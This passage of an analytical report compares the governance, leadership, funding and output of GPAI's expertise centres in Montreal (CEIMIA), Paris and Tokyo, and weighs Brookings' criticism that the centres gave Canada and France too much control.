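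CEIMIA and GPAI launched together on 15 June 2020. That day, the governments of Canada and Quebec published an agreement on Quebec's role (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent*, 2020). Quebec could recommend experts for the working groups and put forward scientific views as part of Canada's delegation. CEIMIA has therefore had to satisfy two governments from the start, while the Paris centre has had to satisfy one.

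Jacques Rajotte became interim executive director in July 2020. He had worked for nearly 40 years as a lawyer and senior executive, including more than 15 in international development, according to Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020).

Sophie Fallaha later took over, on an unknown date. She previously ran CIRAIG, a centre shared by four Canadian and Swiss universities that studies the environmental impact of products over their whole life, according to the Italian Chamber of Commerce in Canada's *Sophie Fallaha* (2024). She was executive director by the time of CEIMIA's *Activity Report* for the year to March 2024 and still held the post in May 2026, when CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) quoted her.

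No director is on record between Rajotte and Fallaha, but the gap is long enough for there to have been another interim director. Montreal's record of its directors is hardly better than Paris's, since both lack a handover date.

### The board and staff

Montréal International named five board members in July 2020. Two worked for the Canadian and Quebec governments. The others came from Montréal International, the research network Obvia and the company Element AI.

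CEIMIA then elected a more international board of nine, with three seats for international members, three for Canadians, two for appointees of the Canadian and Quebec governments, and one for an international organisation. This breakdown comes from an undated notice by the RAI Institute, whose executive director, Ashley Casovan, won a seat. Marc-Étienne Ouimette, who had represented Element AI in 2020, chaired the new board. By then he was Amazon Web Services' global lead on AI policy.

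By March 2025 John Hepburn, former head of the Canadian research organisation Mitacs, had replaced Ouimette as chair. The eight directors included people from ServiceNow, Duke University and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. CEIMIA listed none of them as holding a post in the Canadian or Quebec government.

Only Lyse Langlois, the treasurer, remained of the five people named in 2020. She heads Obvia, a partner of both centres and a founding member of the Paris centre's AI@Work Labs network.

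CEIMIA also has member organisations from government, business, universities and civil society, 18 in all in March 2025. The closest equivalent in Paris is the partners' committee of Inria's Programme Agency. The Cour des comptes considers such committees the agencies' boards in practice. But each has roughly 20 to 40 participants and oversees a whole agency, so it is unlikely to spend much time on a small international office.

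Fallaha is the only senior staff member whose post has a firm date. CEIMIA's *Team and careers* lists Noémie Gervais as working group coordinator, Laëtitia Vu as project coordinator and Caroline Renaud as executive assistant. The page is undated, but it lists the same eight board members as in March 2024, so the staff list is probably from about then. Thomas Mboa and Arnaud Quenneville, apparently also from CEIMIA, helped train African mentors in April 2024.

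### What the Montreal groups did

The Responsible AI group had 35 experts from 20 countries in 2021, according to GPAI (2021). Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Montreal AI institute Mila, and Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University led it. This group and the Data Governance group worked on climate change, pandemics, gender equality, privacy and fair use of data. One project produced a guide to help governments share data for AI, and CEIMIA and its partners tried out the guide in Uruguay, Türkiye and the Nigerian state of Jigawa.

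CEIMIA's climate work also led to Weave, an open database of electricity use built with the Centre for AI and Climate. It holds more than two billion rows of smart-meter data from over two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded from it. Weave is more concrete than most of what the Paris groups produced, although the changes at Sama are a strong example from Paris.

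By March 2025 CEIMIA had counted 87 project outputs since 2021 and more than 60 organisations that had tested or adopted them, which could mean anything from a brief trial to permanent use. No similar count has been found for Paris.

### How much money each centre has

The original Canadian and Quebec commitment comes to at most C$3 million a year. The federal part was for GPAI as well as CEIMIA, so this figure only approximates the centre's budget.

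By March 2025 CEIMIA was also taking part in projects with a total value of more than C$12.1 million. About C$4 million of this was start-up funding and the rest was for expanding projects. It came from several sources:

- **The UK** provided C$3.6 million for projects on data justice and data trusts, and C$2.1 million over three years for the energy database.
- **Singapore** provided C$1.5 million for a demonstration of technology that protects privacy.
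- **Canada's International Development Research Centre** gave C$435,000 for projects supporting low- and middle-income countries.
- **Philanthropic donors** gave C$475,000.

The C$12.1 million is a total for several years, and some of it may have gone directly to CEIMIA's partners, so it is a poor guide to the office's running costs.

No budget or headcount has been found for the Paris centre. The two reports the Cour des comptes published in November 2025 give some context. The research ministry pays most of the seven programme agencies, including Inria's, a subsidy of just under €1 million a year each. Together, the agencies expected to employ the equivalent of 75.3 full-time staff in 2025, more than two-thirds of them (over 50) at Inria's. It is unclear whether Inria's share includes anyone at the Paris centre.

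The second report, the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), covers French AI policy as a whole. The state spent about €1.3 billion on the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and the auditors found gaps in how it tracked the money. Neither report's summary has a figure for the GPAI centre.

### What this means for a director

At CEIMIA, Fallaha works under a board, while the Paris director works within Inria's chain of command. That should give Fallaha more freedom to choose projects, but CEIMIA has to consider its home governments. One of its official objectives is to promote AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and 86% of its projects in 2024–25 had a Canadian partner. In May 2026, Fallaha said CEIMIA intended to align its future work with Canada's forthcoming AI strategy.

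A separate board, which the Paris director does not have to manage, can also bring in other interests. An Amazon policy executive chaired CEIMIA's board while the centre was supporting work on responsible AI. There is no evidence that this affected a project, but it is an obvious conflict of interest to watch for.

CEIMIA can seek grants and donations in its own name and run projects outside GPAI. In 2024 its priorities included developing its own projects and diversifying its funding. The Paris centre can also receive project money, but the funder's contract would be with Inria.

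The Paris director has more security in return. Inria would still exist if GPAI ended, and it could move the centre's staff to other work. CEIMIA is more vulnerable if its governments lose interest.

CEIMIA publishes activity reports, and an outside firm, Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, audited its accounts for the year to March 2024 and found them fair. But CEIMIA chooses its own performance measures, and some, such as its number of LinkedIn followers, are weak evidence of whether its projects work.

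Inria faces tougher scrutiny than CEIMIA. The National Assembly's finance committee asked for the audit of the programme agencies, and the auditors questioned the agencies' costs and management. But this scrutiny focuses on large institutions, so the public can learn much more in Montreal than in Paris about what the head of the GPAI office did with public money.

### The Tokyo centre

Japan proposed a third centre at GPAI's ministerial meeting in India in December 2023, and the members approved it. The centre opened at NICT on 1 July 2024 to support work on generative AI, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*. Like the Paris centre and unlike the one in Montreal, it is part of a national research institute.

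Yuko Harayama heads the Tokyo centre as secretary-general. She was an executive director at the Japanese research institute RIKEN when she co-chaired the Future of Work group, according to Harayama and Bauer. She was therefore one of the experts the Paris centre supported before she ran a centre herself.

The three centres' main joint event is the innovation workshop, where experts and government officials spend two days planning projects. CEIMIA designed the format and held the first workshop in Montreal in September 2023, with help from the Paris centre. The Paris centre held the second in May 2024, with 120 participants from 24 countries.

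Tokyo's turn came on 28 and 29 May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, 137 of them in person, and government agencies supplied 44% of the participants. They divided into 12 groups to work on four themes, which led to these main proposals:

- **AI in poorer countries:** "living labs" to collect and share good ways of using AI.
- **Rules for AI:** a detailed map of how different countries' and organisations' frameworks overlap or conflict.
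- **Language and culture:** a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages.
- **Open-source AI:** a study of what is missing from existing tools for safe and responsible use.

The first and third have become GPAI Associated Projects for 2026, according to the OECD. That is a decent result for a two-day meeting, although the projects' value is still unproven.

The directors of the three centres and an OECD official presented the workshop's main conclusions. The ITU Association of Japan names only Harayama among the directors, so its account does not help to date Simard's appointment.

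The fourth workshop, in Brazil in May 2026, was the first held outside the centres' own countries. CEIMIA was the lead organiser, and 75 people attended.

### Did the centres give two countries too much control?

*A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), from the US think tank Brookings, makes the sharpest criticism of the original design. It argues that Canada and France wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and that they gave the Montreal and Paris centres oversight of the working groups. Two countries therefore organised all the substantive work, and the other members felt little ownership of it.

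Formally, GPAI's Council made the major decisions, as Digital Watch notes, and every member had a seat on it.

Brookings' point had some merit in practice, because the same two offices handled the experts' daily business, and that kind of work brings influence even without a vote. The innovation workshops involved other governments more directly in planning projects, but they began more than three years after GPAI's launch.

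Brookings also argued that having national centres made the working groups hard to fund, because governments find it almost impossible to give money to another government. This criticism applies more to Paris than to Montreal, because CEIMIA is not part of a government and its projects received British and Singaporean money.

The third complaint was that unstable funding caused frequent staff turnover. Brookings doesn't say whether it meant turnover at the centres, the Secretariat or both. The passage is about GPAI's whole budget, including the Secretariat's need for money, so it is weak evidence about the Paris centre. Too few Paris staff are known by name to show how often people left, although Edouard Havis appears in GPAI reports from 2022 to 2024.

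There is also a good case for national centres. Canada, France and Japan fund their own offices, so the other members get staff and project support without paying for it. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least US$5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, and GPAI's members had never promised that. The centres could also keep working while the members negotiated the Secretariat's future in 2023 and 2024.

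The members kept the centres in the 2024 agreement, but moved much of the work on official reports to the OECD. This was a sensible response to the criticism. Canada and France lost some control over GPAI's official work, but the centres could still run practical projects that their own governments were willing to pay for.
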